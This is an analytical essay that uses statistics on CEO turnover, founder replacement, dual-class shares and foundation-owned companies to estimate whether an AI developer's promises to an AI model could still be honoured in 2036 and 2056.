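Search firms sell advice on succession, so they have a reason to stress how unsettled the job has become. Turnover in 2025 was fairly ordinary by the standards of the past fifty years. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2006) cites earlier work in which annual turnover at large American companies was about 10% in both the 1970s and the 1980s, then rose to 11.3% in the following decade. The paper's own figure for 1998 to 2005 is 12.8%. All these rates exclude chief executives who lost their jobs in takeovers.

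### Why the tenure of leavers misleads

News reports usually quote the average tenure of chief executives who left in a given year, but those now in office should not be expected to have the same average tenure. The average for those leaving S&P 1500 companies was 8.5 years in 2025, down from 10.3 in 2021. For the S&P 500, it was 11.8 years in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Global CEO Turnover Index* by O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe.

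Suppose one company replaces its chief executive every two years and another every twenty. Over twenty years, ten chief executives leave the first company and one leaves the second. These eleven served an average of 3.6 years. But on any given day, the two chief executives in office are serving terms of two and twenty years, an average of 11. Short terms dominate a list of departures because companies that replace their chief executives often add more names to it.

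The leavers' average also responds slowly to changes in turnover. If every board became half as likely to replace its chief executive, those in office could expect to stay twice as long. But that year's leavers would have served about as long as the previous year's, so the average would hardly move. When few people leave, one very long tenure can also distort the average. The 11.8-year figure is based on only 22 departures, and a single leaver with forty years in the job would have added 1.3 years to it.

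Some surveys instead report how long current chief executives have served so far. Equilar's *CEO Tenure Has Increased Nearly One Full Year Since 2005* (2016) reported an average of 7.4 years and a median of 6.0 for the S&P 500 in 2014. Those terms were unfinished, so the figures have the same censoring problem as the ages of companies that still exist. The yearly turnover rate is a better starting point for a forecast than either kind of average.

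### Ten and thirty years ahead

If 11.2% of chief executives leave each year, 30% are still in the job after ten years and 3% after thirty. Half leave in just under six years. Over thirty years a company can expect 30 × 0.112, or 3.4, changes of chief executive. A company that made a promise in 2026 would therefore typically be on its second chief executive by 2036 and its fourth or fifth by 2056.

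Spencer Stuart's rate covers only companies that stay in the index, so it misses chief executives who leave when their company is bought. Kaplan and Minton included them in a study that followed companies from the Fortune 500 lists between 1992 and 2005. They counted a chief executive as gone after a merger unless that person ran the combined company. Boards changed their chief executive at a rate of 11.8% a year. Takeovers, bankruptcies and delistings added 3.1 percentage points, for a total of 14.9%. At that rate, 20% of chief executives remain after ten years and fewer than 1% after thirty.

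The total ranged from 6.4% in 2003 to 25.0% in 2000, near the peak of a merger wave. It averaged 12.7% a year before 1998 and 16.5% afterwards. *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States*, which uses a later version of the study with data to 2007, likewise reports that about one in six Fortune 500 chief executives lost the job each year.

### Does the risk change with tenure and age?

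These forecasts assume that a chief executive is equally likely to leave in every year of the job. Spencer Stuart's breakdown of chief executives who left in 2025 allows a rough check of this assumption, as long as boards had appointed about the same number each year.

| Time in the job on leaving | Leavers in 2025 | Expected at a constant 11.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 37% | 45% |
| 5 to 10 years | 37% | 25% |
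| More than 10 years | 26% | 30% |

The actual pattern implies that about 9% of the chief executives still in office leave each year in the first five years, and about 16% in each of the next five. After ten years, 26% are still in office, close to the 30% that the constant rate predicts. The constant rate does not match the timing of departures, but it is accurate enough for a ten-year forecast. It fits the S&P 500 better in the early years, since 45% of the chief executives who left those companies had done so by the five-year mark, compared with 29% at small companies.

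Many people think chief executives are most at risk of losing their jobs in years three to five. Spencer Stuart finds that the results of strong and weak chief executives diverge most clearly in those years, which would give boards a reason to replace the weak ones. Russell Reynolds reports that departures after 30 to 36 months in the job rose 79% in 2025, though a six-month window probably contains few people.

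Long-run evidence suggests that the risk varies less with time in the job. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, studied companies in the S&P 1500 indices from 1993 to 2011. They estimate that a chief executive's yearly chance of leaving because of poor results was 7.0% in the second year, 6.2% in the seventh and eighth years, and 5.3% from the seventeenth year onwards. Any peak between years three and five was therefore probably modest. Long service gave little protection, because boards reacted to the most recent three or four years of results and largely ignored older successes.

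Age matters more, since departures unrelated to performance peaked when chief executives were between 64 and 66. New appointees in 2025 were 54 on average, and someone who took over at that age in 2026 would be 64 in 2036 and 84 in 2056. The 3% chance of lasting thirty years is therefore far too high for an ordinary appointee, and comes mostly from assuming a constant rate of departure. Chief executives do stay somewhat later than they used to. More than 11% of those in the S&P 500 are now aged 65 to 69, up from 7% in 2017, according to Conference Board figures reported by ESG Dive. But those who last thirty years normally took charge young, and most people who take charge young founded the company.

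Kaplan and Minton also traced fixed groups of chief executives. Of those in office in 1992, 35% were still there in 1997, whereas turnover of 12.7% a year implies 51%. Of those in office in 1998, just before several years of unusually high turnover, 24% remained in 2003. Ageing could explain part of the gap, because yearly rates include newly appointed successors, who seldom leave at once, while everyone in a fixed group gets older. It is unlikely to explain all of it. If each group had kept shrinking at the same rate for another five years, 12% of the 1992 group and 6% of the 1998 group would have remained after ten years. An estimate that 20% of chief executives of very large companies remain after ten years may therefore be optimistic.

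### Dismissals and retirements

Companies don't have to explain why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer the departure to look voluntary. Spencer Stuart classed 90% of departures in 2024 as planned, a category that includes retirements, moves to other jobs and exits for personal reasons. It classed only 8% as resignations under pressure.

Researchers have tried to identify forced departures that companies don't announce as such. Kaplan and Minton counted a departure as forced if the press reported a firing or a policy dispute, or if the person was under 60 and the first report didn't mention death, poor health or another job. By this rule, boards forced out 1.87% of chief executives a year, about a sixth of all the changes that boards made. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* uses a score that rises with each sign of a forced departure, such as short notice,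 a falling share price or a missing explanation. Laxman Narasimhan, who left Starbucks after 17 months, scored 9.

*A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) describes a more transparent source, an open database. Coders read the public record of each departure and recorded a reason, with separate categories for retirement, illness, death, dismissal for poor performance and dismissal over legal or personal conduct. Other researchers can check a judgement they doubt, which they can't do when a study reports only totals. But the coders relied on what companies and journalists chose to disclose.

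Jenter and Lewellen avoid judging individual cases. They assume that chief executives of the best-performing tenth of companies leave for reasons unrelated to performance, such as age, and that these reasons apply equally everywhere. Any extra turnover at weaker companies must then come from weaker results. If P is the turnover rate at a given level of performance and Q is the rate in the top tenth, the chance of a departure caused by performance is

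(P − Q) / (1 − Q)

Each year, 18.7% of chief executives left companies in the bottom tenth by results, compared with 7.7% in the top tenth. This implies that poor results led to the departure of 12% of the chief executives in the bottom tenth who would not otherwise have left that year. Across all companies the average was 4.4% a year, or 38% of the total turnover of 11.7%. This method assumes that every departure at a top company is unrelated to results, which is too strict. A second method relaxes that assumption and raises the share to 55%.

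Poor results therefore cause roughly two to three times as many departures as most studies label as forced (13% to 21% of the total). Many of the departures that poor results cause but studies don't label as forced look like retirements. Even "voluntary" departures were twice as common at the worst-performing 5% of companies as at the best-performing 5% (13.7% a year compared with 6.8%).

The cause of a chief executive's departure matters to someone holding a promise, because a successor appointed after poor results usually arrives when money is short and the board wants changes. Such departures also come in clusters. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that boards were more likely to fire a chief executive after the whole industry had done badly, which one person could hardly have caused. Kaplan and Minton estimate that after 1997 an 18% fall in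 the S&P 500 raised turnover by 2.9 percentage points. A slump in AI shares could therefore bring new leaders to several developers at once, when they could least afford to keep their promises.

Good results protect chief executives less than they used to. According to the Conference Board, 12% of S&P 500 companies in the top three quarters by shareholder return changed chief executive in 2025, up from 7% in 2024. The rate in the bottom quarter was 14%.

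Misconduct accounts for few departures, but the number is growing. Ewen (2026), in *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*, reports 17 in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 8 in all of 2024 and 5 in 2025. Not every such exit is permanent. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November 2026, and NPR reported that the company reinstated Huang on 23 November. A list of announced departures would include this resignation, but Kaplan and Minton's method would leave it out because it compares the person in charge each spring with the person in charge the next, and leaving it out would be right for a promise due decades later.

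### Do successors change policy?

The leader test assumes that a new chief executive puts old promises at risk. The best-known evidence that individual leaders matter is Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003), which followed about 500 top executives who moved between large American companies. If a company borrows more after an executive arrives, and that executive's previous company also borrowed unusually heavily, the borrowing probably reflects the executive's own style. After allowing for lasting differences between companies and for the year, Bertrand and Schoar found consistent personal styles in acquisitions, debt, dividends and cost-cutting.

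The weakness of this method is that boards don't choose chief executives at random. A board that has already decided to cut costs will look for a cost-cutter, and the cuts might have come under anyone it hired. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore looked at chief executives who left because of death, illness or normal retirement, since the timing of these departures had nothing to do with the company's direction. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures, though they did change more than usual after others.

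The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the successor causes the change, but someone who is owed a payment mainly needs to know when change is likely. On this evidence, the risk to that payment is greatest when a board replaces its chief executive in order to do something different, and lower when the chief executive retires as planned. Shareholders sometimes push for a replacement to force a change. Russell Reynolds describes removing the chief executive as activist investors' most direct way to force a new direction, and cites a Barclays count of 32 chief executives who resigned within a year of an activist campaign in 2025, up from 24 in 2023.

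*CEO turnover and the firm's investment decisions* (Weisbach, 1995) found that companies became more likely to sell off a past acquisition at a loss around a change of chief executive, whether the old one had retired or resigned. The departing leader had presumably been reluctant to admit a mistake, and the successor had no such reason to keep the acquisition. A successor could similarly abandon a costly promise to an AI model and blame the predecessor for making it. Stored weights are at less risk, since deleting them would save almost no money.

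All these studies measure spending, borrowing and deals. They don't record whether companies kept informal pledges, so they support the leader test only indirectly.

### Insiders and outsiders

A successor from inside the company may have helped to make the promise or worked with the people who did. In 2025, 60% of new chief executives in the S&P 1500 were promoted from within. The share was 73% in the S&P 500, 55% in technology, media and telecommunications, and 50% at small companies.

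These shares depend on how "insider" is defined. O'Kelley and Combe put the insider share in the S&P 500 at 88% for the first half of 2026, but they count members of the company's board as insiders. Spencer Stuart counts them as outsiders, which would lower the share to 75%, because four of the 32 appointments went to board members. But Spencer Stuart also counts as insiders people who joined from elsewhere and became chief executive within 18 months, and they might never have met the people who made a ten-year-old promise.

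Outsiders seem likely to change more than insiders, and Spencer Stuart says boards are more likely to choose them when they want to take a business in a new direction. That makes it hard to interpret a comparison of the two groups, for the same reason as with Bertrand and Schoar's executives. Karaevli and Zajac (2013), in *When Do Outsider CEOs Generate Strategic Change?*, describe the earlier evidence as mixed. They found that outsiders changed more when the company had been stable before they arrived. At a company in trouble, an insider may have to change the business just as much as an outsider would.

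Insiders are therefore probably somewhat safer successors at a healthy company, but over a long wait the successors are unlikely to all be insiders. If each appointment had a 60% chance of going to an insider, the chance of three insiders in a row would be 22%. At the S&P 500's rate of 73%, it would be 39%. The chance would be higher at companies that habitually promote from within. At other companies, at least one outsider will more likely than not have inherited a promise made in 2026 by 2056.

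## Founders who run their own companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI run companies they helped found. Founders are usually more attached to their company than hired chief executives are, and may hold enough votes to block their own dismissal. Ordinary turnover rates could therefore overstate how likely the two are to leave. However, most start-up founders lose the chief executive job early.

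### Why investors replace founders

*The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders had given up the chief executive's job by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their company's stock-market listing. Losing half in three years is a rate of about 21% a year, nearly twice that of chief executives in the S&P 1500.

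Wasserman told Voyles, in an interview for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, that 52% of founders were no longer chief executive by their third round of fundraising. Nearly three-quarters of those had not stepped down voluntarily. Venture capital funds normally invest only if they get the power to replace the founder, so a founder who takes their money no longer decides who runs the company.

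Success can lead to a founder's replacement. According to a Stanford talk, STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), the risk rises when the company finishes developing its product and when it raises more money. A finished product needs someone who can sell it and manage a growing staff, which its inventor may do badly, and each round of funding tends to give investors more say. Wasserman calls this the paradox of entrepreneurial success, a phrase from the title of his 2003 paper on founder succession. It is a problem for anyone relying on a founder's promise, because the founder's position weakens just as the company becomes able to pay.

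Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* found that among 6,130 American start-ups, those whose founder still controlled the board or was chief executive were significantly less valuable. This suggests that founders lower a company's value by keeping control, but the cause could run the other way if the most promising companies attract investors who insist on control.

*New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) studied 4,172 Danish start-ups. Its results are consistent with founders being replaced as chief executive more often at both the worst and the best performers. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

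### What follows a replacement

It is hard to tell from such figures whether changing the leader helps, because investors often act when a company is already in trouble. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, addressed this by studying changes in state law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a rival. Stricter enforcement leaves fewer experienced executives free to move, so investors find it harder to replace a founder. Fourteen states changed their rules at different times, for reasons that had little to do with any one start-up.

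In a simple comparison, start-ups did worse after replacing a founder, but once the legal changes were taken into account, replacement made a stock-market listing or an attractive sale more likely. The benefit seemed larger when the founder left the company altogether. This method assumes that the legal changes affected start-ups only through founder replacement. That assumption is questionable because the same laws also affect whom a start-up can hire for all its other jobs.

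Ewens and Marx found that only 15% of their 11,929 companies replaced a founder, far fewer than Wasserman's figures suggest. The share may be low because many start-ups probably closed while the founder was still in charge, and because a database assembled from several sources is likely to miss some changes. Almost 40% of the replaced founders appear to have stayed at the company in another role, where they could at least remind a successor of their promises.

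Replacing a founder can thus improve a company's chance of surviving to pay its debts, but it removes the person who took them on. A founder's sudden death is more damaging. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found that they did large, lasting harm to growth and profits, and reduced sales by about 60% on average. Small start-ups often closed, while larger ones mostly survived. The two results are compatible because investors choose which founders to replace and can find a successor first.

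### Founders who reach the stock market

*Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020) has the best evidence on founders who take their companies public. It covers 652 American companies that received their first venture capital between 1990 and 2012 and later listed. A founder was chief executive of 269 of them (41%) when they listed. Of those founders, 209 were still chief executive one year later, and 138 (51%) were after three years. About 20% of those remaining left the job each year, almost the same rate as among Wasserman's start-ups.

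Just over half of the losses happened because the company left the stock market. Buyers acquired 32 of the founder-led companies within three years, and another 38 delisted for other reasons, such as bankruptcy. At the 197 companies that stayed public, 70% of the founders kept the job, so about 11% left each year. This matches the current rate for all S&P 1500 chief executives. Founders are usually younger than hired chief executives, so probably fewer of these departures were retirements.

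Most of these companies were small, with a median value of $252 million when they listed, and about half had received their first venture capital between 1995 and 1999. The dot-com crash therefore accounts for some of the losses. But within this group, Broughman and Fried found no sign that founders who earned more for their investors were more likely to keep control, and in some of their calculations those founders were less likely to keep it.

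The chances are much lower for a founder who has only just raised venture capital. Among 11,104 companies first funded between 1990 and 2002, about 6% of founders took their company public as chief executive, and 3% were still in the job three years later. Most of the companies that succeeded did so by being acquired.

### Shares with extra votes

Some founders protect themselves with a second class of shares that carries extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of the founder's shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. The founder has 100 votes and the other owners have 90, so the founder has a majority with 10% of the equity.

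Such arrangements used to be rare among venture-backed companies. About 5% of the companies in Broughman and Fried's sample listed with two classes of shares, and 15% of those first funded from 2005 onwards did. Founders held an average of 24% of the votes at companies with two classes and 10% at the others, but a founder was chief executive at 41% of the companies in each group. Only 34 companies had two classes, so a moderate effect on whether a founder was chief executive could have gone undetected.

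Founders also lost voting power quickly. The study describes control as strong if a founder is chief executive and the founders together hold at least 30% of the votes. About 7% of the companies met this condition when they listed, but only 2.5% did three years later. Founders lost strong control faster than they lost the chief executive's job because they could also fall below 30% by selling shares or when the company issued new ones.

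Three years is a short period, and most of the longer examples are famous companies. Mark Zuckerberg has kept a majority of the votes at Meta since it listed in 2012. Larry Page stepped down as chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, but he and his co-founder kept their voting majority. Survivorship bias makes such companies a poor guide to how long founder control usually lasts. Many companies' rules also turn extra-vote shares into ordinary ones when the holder sells them or dies, and some set a date when the extra votes expire.

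Anthropic's special share should last longer than a block of extra-vote shares because the founders can sell their other shares without reducing the special share's votes. But it protects the seven co-founders as a group better than it protects any one of them as chief executive, because the trust would generally choose most of the board, which appoints the chief executive.

### Founders of large companies

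Founders who last can stay a very long time. Spencer Stuart's *From Founder-Led to Founder-Inspired* (2024) reports that founders who left the top job at S&P 1500 companies had served 21 years on average. The average for all chief executives who left in 2025 was 8.5 years. Taken at face value, an average of 21 years implies that about 5% of founders leave each year.

That rate is probably too low. The average includes only founders who were still in charge when their company grew large enough to join the index, so none of them could have left before then. Suppose, for illustration, that the average company joined twelve years after its founding. The founders could then have left in only nine of their 21 years, and the rate would be 11%. The average also omits founders who still hold the job, which tends to make the rate too high. A range of 5% to 11% seems fair.

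When they stepped down, 45% of these founders stayed on as chair of the board, compared with 33% of other chief executives. The company fails the leader test when the founder steps down, though a founder who made the promise and stays on as chair still has some influence. Founders' successors tend to leave sooner. Of those appointed between 2015 and 2022, 21% lost the job within two years, compared with 16% of all new chief executives. Spencer Stuart says that in almost every such handover it has seen, the successor finds that the founder's management team is not quite right. Other people who remember an old promise may therefore leave soon after the founder.

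Large technology companies are a closer match for an AI developer. Egon Zehnder, another search firm, produced and published *Tech-Ade of Change*, which covers successions from 2015 to 2025 at 186 listed technology and AI companies with revenue above $5 billion. It measures where chief executives came from, how old they were and how long they served. Of the appointees, 78% came from inside the company, and 12% of those insiders were founders who stayed in charge as the company grew.

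The study gives no yearly turnover rate, but its percentages allow an estimate. For each of three periods, it gives the percentage of chief executives who served for different lengths of time. These percentages are consistent with totals of 87 people for 2016–2019 and 68 each for 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. If these were all departures, 223 chief executives left in ten years, or 12% of the 186 companies each year. Large technology companies would then have about the same turnover as other large companies, at least when most of their leaders are hired rather than founders. Egon Zehnder doesn't report founders' departures separately, so we can't tell from its data how much longer founders stay.

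### The limit set by age

A founder with complete control still grows old. Based on American life tables, about 95% of men and 97% of women aged 45 live at least another ten years, and about two-thirds of the men and three-quarters of the women live at least another thirty. Rich people live longer than average, so a successful founder's chances are better.

Retirement at 70 would limit how long leaders stay in charge more than death would. A leader aged 45 in 2026 will be 55 in 2036, and the chance of being alive and under 70 then is about 95%. By 2056 that leader will be 75, so the chance is zero. Only someone younger than 40 in 2026 can be under 70 in 2056. Altman, born in 1985, turns 71 that year, and Amodei, born in 1983, turns 73.

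Many leaders work well past the usual retirement age, and 70 is not a firm limit. In Egon Zehnder's group, 11% of current chief executives in the Americas and 29% in the Asia-Pacific region are 65 or older. Founders with secure voting control can ignore the retirement policies that boards apply to hired managers. But staying in charge until 75 is unusual enough that a constant yearly departure rate will overstate a founder's chances of still being in charge in 2056.

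### A resignation that lasted eleven days

Jensen Huang's brief absence from Nvidia in November 2026 shows how one founder can distort these statistics. He had led the company for 33 years when he resigned. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, ran it until the board brought him back. A list of announcements could therefore show two departures, Huang's after 33 years and Kress's after 11 days, with an average tenure of 16.5 years.

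Stanciuc (2026), in *'I can't wait to get back to work'*, notes that the board had ruled out Huang's return six days before it announced his reinstatement. A study whose data ended in those six days would have recorded a permanent departure, even if it had waited for the company's confirmation. OpenAI's brief removal of Altman in 2023 raises the same problem.

### A hazard range for founders

The yearly chance that a founder stops being chief executive depends mainly on how far the company has come.

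| Founder's company | Exits that count | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with outside investors | Loss of the job | about 20% |
| Listed within the past three years | Loss of the job, takeover or delisting | about 20% |
| Listed within the past three years | Loss of the job while the company stays public | about 11% |
| Large and established | Loss of the job while the company stays independent | 5–11% |

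The last row fits the founder of a large AI developer best, although a newly listed developer also faces the takeover and failure risks of new listings. A founder with secure votes belongs near 5%, and one whom the board can freely dismiss belongs near 11%, no better than a hired chief executive. If the company stays independent, the founder has a 33% to 61% chance of still running it after ten years.

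A constant departure rate would give a founder a 4% to 22% chance of still being in charge after thirty years, but age lowers this. If the same rates apply to a founder who is 45 in 2026 until the age of 70, and the rate then rises to a guessed 20% a year, the chance of still being in charge in 2056 is between 2% and 11%.

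## Companies owned by foundations

A founder who wants a company to stay independent after they retire or die can give the controlling shares to a foundation, which has no owners and no natural lifespan. Researchers call such an owner an industrial foundation. Industrial foundations control the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and Bosch in Germany and Tata in India have similar owners. Foundation-owned companies account for an estimated 5% to 10% of economic activity in Denmark.

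The foundation's charter often obliges it to look after the company. Of 119 Danish charters that researchers examined, 68% required the foundation to act in the company's best interest, and some forbid it to sell its shares in the company except in an economic crisis. The foundation itself has no shareholders to demand dividends or heirs to sell its stake.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* that a long-term owner such as a foundation makes a company's informal promises more believable. An owner that expects to stay will face the consequences of breaking its word. Employees may therefore work harder now because they trust the company to reward them later, even though no court would enforce the arrangement. A pledge to an AI model is also an informal promise, so the same reasoning applies to it.

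### The Danish evidence

Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies a year. They left out financial firms and very small companies.

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Survive past age 40 | 30% | 10% |
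| Disappear between ages 30 and 60 | 30% | 80% |

The last row implies a hazard of 1.2% a year for foundation-owned companies and 5.4% for the others. A company counted as gone if it stopped filing accounts and the register later listed it as inactive. This includes companies that closed and those absorbed in a merger, but a company that a buyer kept as a separate subsidiary would still count as a survivor. The measure therefore falls between the successor test and the independence test.

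The survival figures combine ten years of exits among companies of different ages, rather than following the same companies for forty years, and they may overstate survival among the older ones. Thomsen and colleagues allow for companies that were still going when the data ended, but mention no allowance for those that closed before the data began. A company founded in 1920 could enter the sample only by lasting until 2003. Counting it as at risk of closing since 1920 would make survival look too high, especially in the foundation-owned group, which contains more old companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a 2018 working draft by Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, put survival past age 40 at 60% instead of 30%, so the figure seems to depend heavily on the sample or the method.

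Foundation ownership makes less difference to how long managers stay. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) examined Danish companies with at least 20 employees, most of which had only one or two executives. At least one executive left in 15% of years at foundation-owned companies and 11% at others, but the foundation-owned companies were larger and had more executives who could leave. Among companies with at least 100 employees, the figure was 17% for both groups. After adjusting for the number of executives, size, industry and finances, the odds of a departure were about a fifth lower at these larger companies if a foundation owned them, but there was no clear difference in the full sample.

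If a foundation reduced the turnover rate of American chief executives by a fifth, from 11.2% to about 9%, 39% of them would still be in the job after ten years instead of 30%. After thirty years, 6% would remain instead of 3%, so the lower turnover would help very little if someone needs the same person in charge in 2056.

Foundations are also no more patient than other owners when a company loses money. Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies normally had about 7 fewer manager departures per 100 company-years than comparable companies, but the difference disappeared after a loss-making year. They had about 7 more departures than family companies after such a year. Foundation ownership therefore doesn't remove the risk that new managers arrive when money is short.

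The closest evidence on informal promises concerns employees, and it is mixed. Thomsen and colleagues built an index from changes in staff numbers and wages, and found no significant difference between foundation-owned companies and others. A review chapter, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), cites other research in which foundation-owned companies paid well and fired people less often. According to the chapter, foundation ownership works only where governance is good, which is not guaranteed.

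### Do foundations preserve companies?

A foundation typically begins when a founder donates shares in an established business, perhaps thirty years after starting it. Companies that failed before then are therefore missing from the group. Suppose every company faces a 4% annual hazard of failure, whoever owns it, and some founders set up a foundation when the company turns thirty. Then 20% of all companies would reach forty, but 67% of the foundation-owned ones would, because they had all already reached thirty.

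Thomsen and colleagues also compare companies between the ages of 30 and 60, which removes much of this bias. But some foundations took over companies that were already older than 30, and founders may prefer this form of ownership for businesses that are already stable. The foundation-owned companies also had about 21 times as many employees on average, and large companies last longer regardless of who owns them.

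To try to account for such differences, the working draft paired foundation-owned companies with others that, judging by their measurable characteristics, were about as likely to have a foundation as owner. Most of the differences in the stability of ownership then became too small to distinguish from chance. For example, before matching, the largest owner reduced its stake in 3% of cases at foundation-owned companies and 5% at the others. After matching, the figures were 5% and 6%. Foundation-owned companies still had less debt, at 46% of assets compared with 61%. But the researchers had doubts about the matches, because Denmark has few similar companies in the same industries.

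The published study instead adjusts statistically for size, profitability and industry. After adjustment, foundation-owned companies had 36% lower odds of closing or merging in a given year than all other companies. Among companies with at least 100 employees, the odds were 58% lower. Compared with family-owned companies, the odds were 29% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Families usually mean to keep their companies too, so part of the benefit may come from having a committed owner of any kind.

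The draft argues that the link exists mainly because foundation ownership helps companies last longer. Foundations rarely buy or sell companies, and they own businesses as different as shipping lines and newspapers, so they have not simply picked the safest ones. Founders often set up a foundation because of tax or their family situation. The published version is more cautious and calls it very likely that founders choose foundations for companies suited to that kind of ownership. Settling the question would require something, such as a change in tax law, that led some founders to set up foundations but did not otherwise affect how long their companies lasted.

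The researchers' funding is another reason for some caution, because nine industrial foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, helped pay for the project. The grant agreement did guarantee scientific freedom. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes another project, an international database that will match foundation-owned companies with comparable ones, which should help with the shortage of good Danish matches.

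Even if foundation ownership helps companies last longer, that advantage may not persist until 2056. Kronborg and Thomsen (2009), in *Foreign ownership and long‐term survival*, found that foreign-owned companies in Denmark outlasted domestic ones between 1895 and 2005, but the advantage shrank over time and had disappeared by the last decade of that period.

Foundation ownership probably lengthens company lives somewhat, because it blocks hostile takeovers and goes with lower debt. Companies owned by foundations can still merge. Novo Nordisk was formed in 1989, when two rival companies, each with its own foundation, combined. The 1.2% hazard is also close to the 1.5% a year at which very large companies of all kinds seem to lose their independence. A giant AI developer would therefore probably gain less from a foundation than a medium-sized company would. An American developer would also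 face a legal obstacle, because since 1969 American law has imposed heavy fines, with some exceptions, on private foundations that hold more than about 20% of a business.

### Very old companies

Lists of very old companies are much weaker evidence because of survivorship bias. The best-known entry is Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded, by tradition, in 578. INSEAD's *Kongō Gumi* (2023), a business-school case study, calls the firm the oldest continuously operating business. It focuses on the firm's longevity and only briefly covers its liquidation in 2006.

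Takamatsu, a Japanese construction group, created a subsidiary that took over the temple-building work in January 2006 and adopted the name Kongō Gumi. The magazine Works That Work describes this as an independent business becoming a subsidiary. In a press release, Kongō Gumi (2025) repeats the tradition that it is the world's oldest company, but gives January 2006 as the date of its legal establishment.

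Customers could still have a temple repaired with the same techniques under the same name, but anyone the old company owed money had to claim it in the liquidation unless the buyer had agreed to take on the debt. Kongō Gumi therefore fails the independence test and probably the successor test, although it still appears on lists of surviving companies. A thirty-year guarantee given by the old company in 2000 would have had 24 years left when the company went into liquidation in 2006.

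A few companies would reach such an age by chance, even if none were better at surviving than the others. If 10,000 businesses each had a 0.5% chance of closing each year, about eight would last the 1,428 years from 578 to 2006. Anyone who studied only those eight would probably find shared habits, but many of the other 9,992 might have had the same habits.

### How long foundations and trusts last

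A foundation can preserve a company only if it lasts and keeps to its purpose. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, the economist describes several attempts to make money serve a purpose for centuries. In one, Benjamin Franklin left funds to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for a few hundred years. According to Trammell, Philadelphia spent its share after about a century, while Boston kept its money in low-return municipal bonds. Both cities had the money for a long time, but neither followed the plan closely enough for it to grow as Franklin had hoped.

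A man named Holdeen set up a trust to pay his descendants in a thousand years. After his death his children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would grow until it took over the world, and the judge let them have the money. Trammell adds that family trusts have tended not to last, whereas many American foundations from the late nineteenth century still exist.

Trammell also roughly surveyed foundations and similar institutions from the past thousand years. For those that had clear values and were meant to last, he very tentatively estimated the combined risk of expropriation and drift from their original values at 0.5% a year. The table compares this with two higher, illustrative rates.

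| Loss or drift per year | Still faithful after 10 years | Still faithful after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 86% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% |

The 0.5% may well be too low, because historians remember the institutions that survived better than the ones that vanished, and it is harder to date when an institution drifted from its purpose than when it closed. The Catholic Church, for example, promotes quite different things now than it did in the eleventh century. Some drift is also an improvement, if later trustees understand a problem better than the founder did. There seems to be no systematic count of how often foundations abandon their founders' purposes, so 1% a year is a reasonable working guess, with a range of 0.5% to 2%.

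Sceptics point to the many Islamic charitable endowments, called waqfs, that founders meant to be permanent and that no longer exist. Trammell, quoted in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, replies that these closures were not independent events. A conquering state might seize every endowment in a region at once. If such a seizure had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, an endowment would have a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. Splitting it into a billion tiny endowments in the same place would in most cases produce a billion failures without changing the underlying risk. The essay disputes Trammell's argument and holds that no legal structure can reliably protect a charity for that long.

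Both sides are discussing centuries, and lasting thirty years is much easier. But the argument about waves also matters over shorter periods. If two foundations each have a 74% chance of lasting thirty years, and their risks are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them will. If both operate under the same government and laws, a single decision could end both.

### What this means for payments to an AI

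The proposal that an independent foundation hold what a developer owes an AI differs from the Danish model, in which the foundation owns the company. A Danish foundation is supposed to protect the business, and its board could reasonably conclude that an expensive, unenforceable pledge to a model threatens it. A foundation created to make the payment would not have this conflict. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* mentions a similar arrangement, in which donors who fear that their own values will drift give their money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution.

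A foundation is not obviously more durable than a very large company. It has a 74% chance of being faithful after thirty years, while such a company has an 88% chance of leaving a legal successor. But the people running the successor may not want to pay, and the founder who made the promise has only a 2% to 11% chance of still running the company by then. A foundation's main advantage is therefore that it exists to pay, so whoever runs it in 2056 would need a reason not to.

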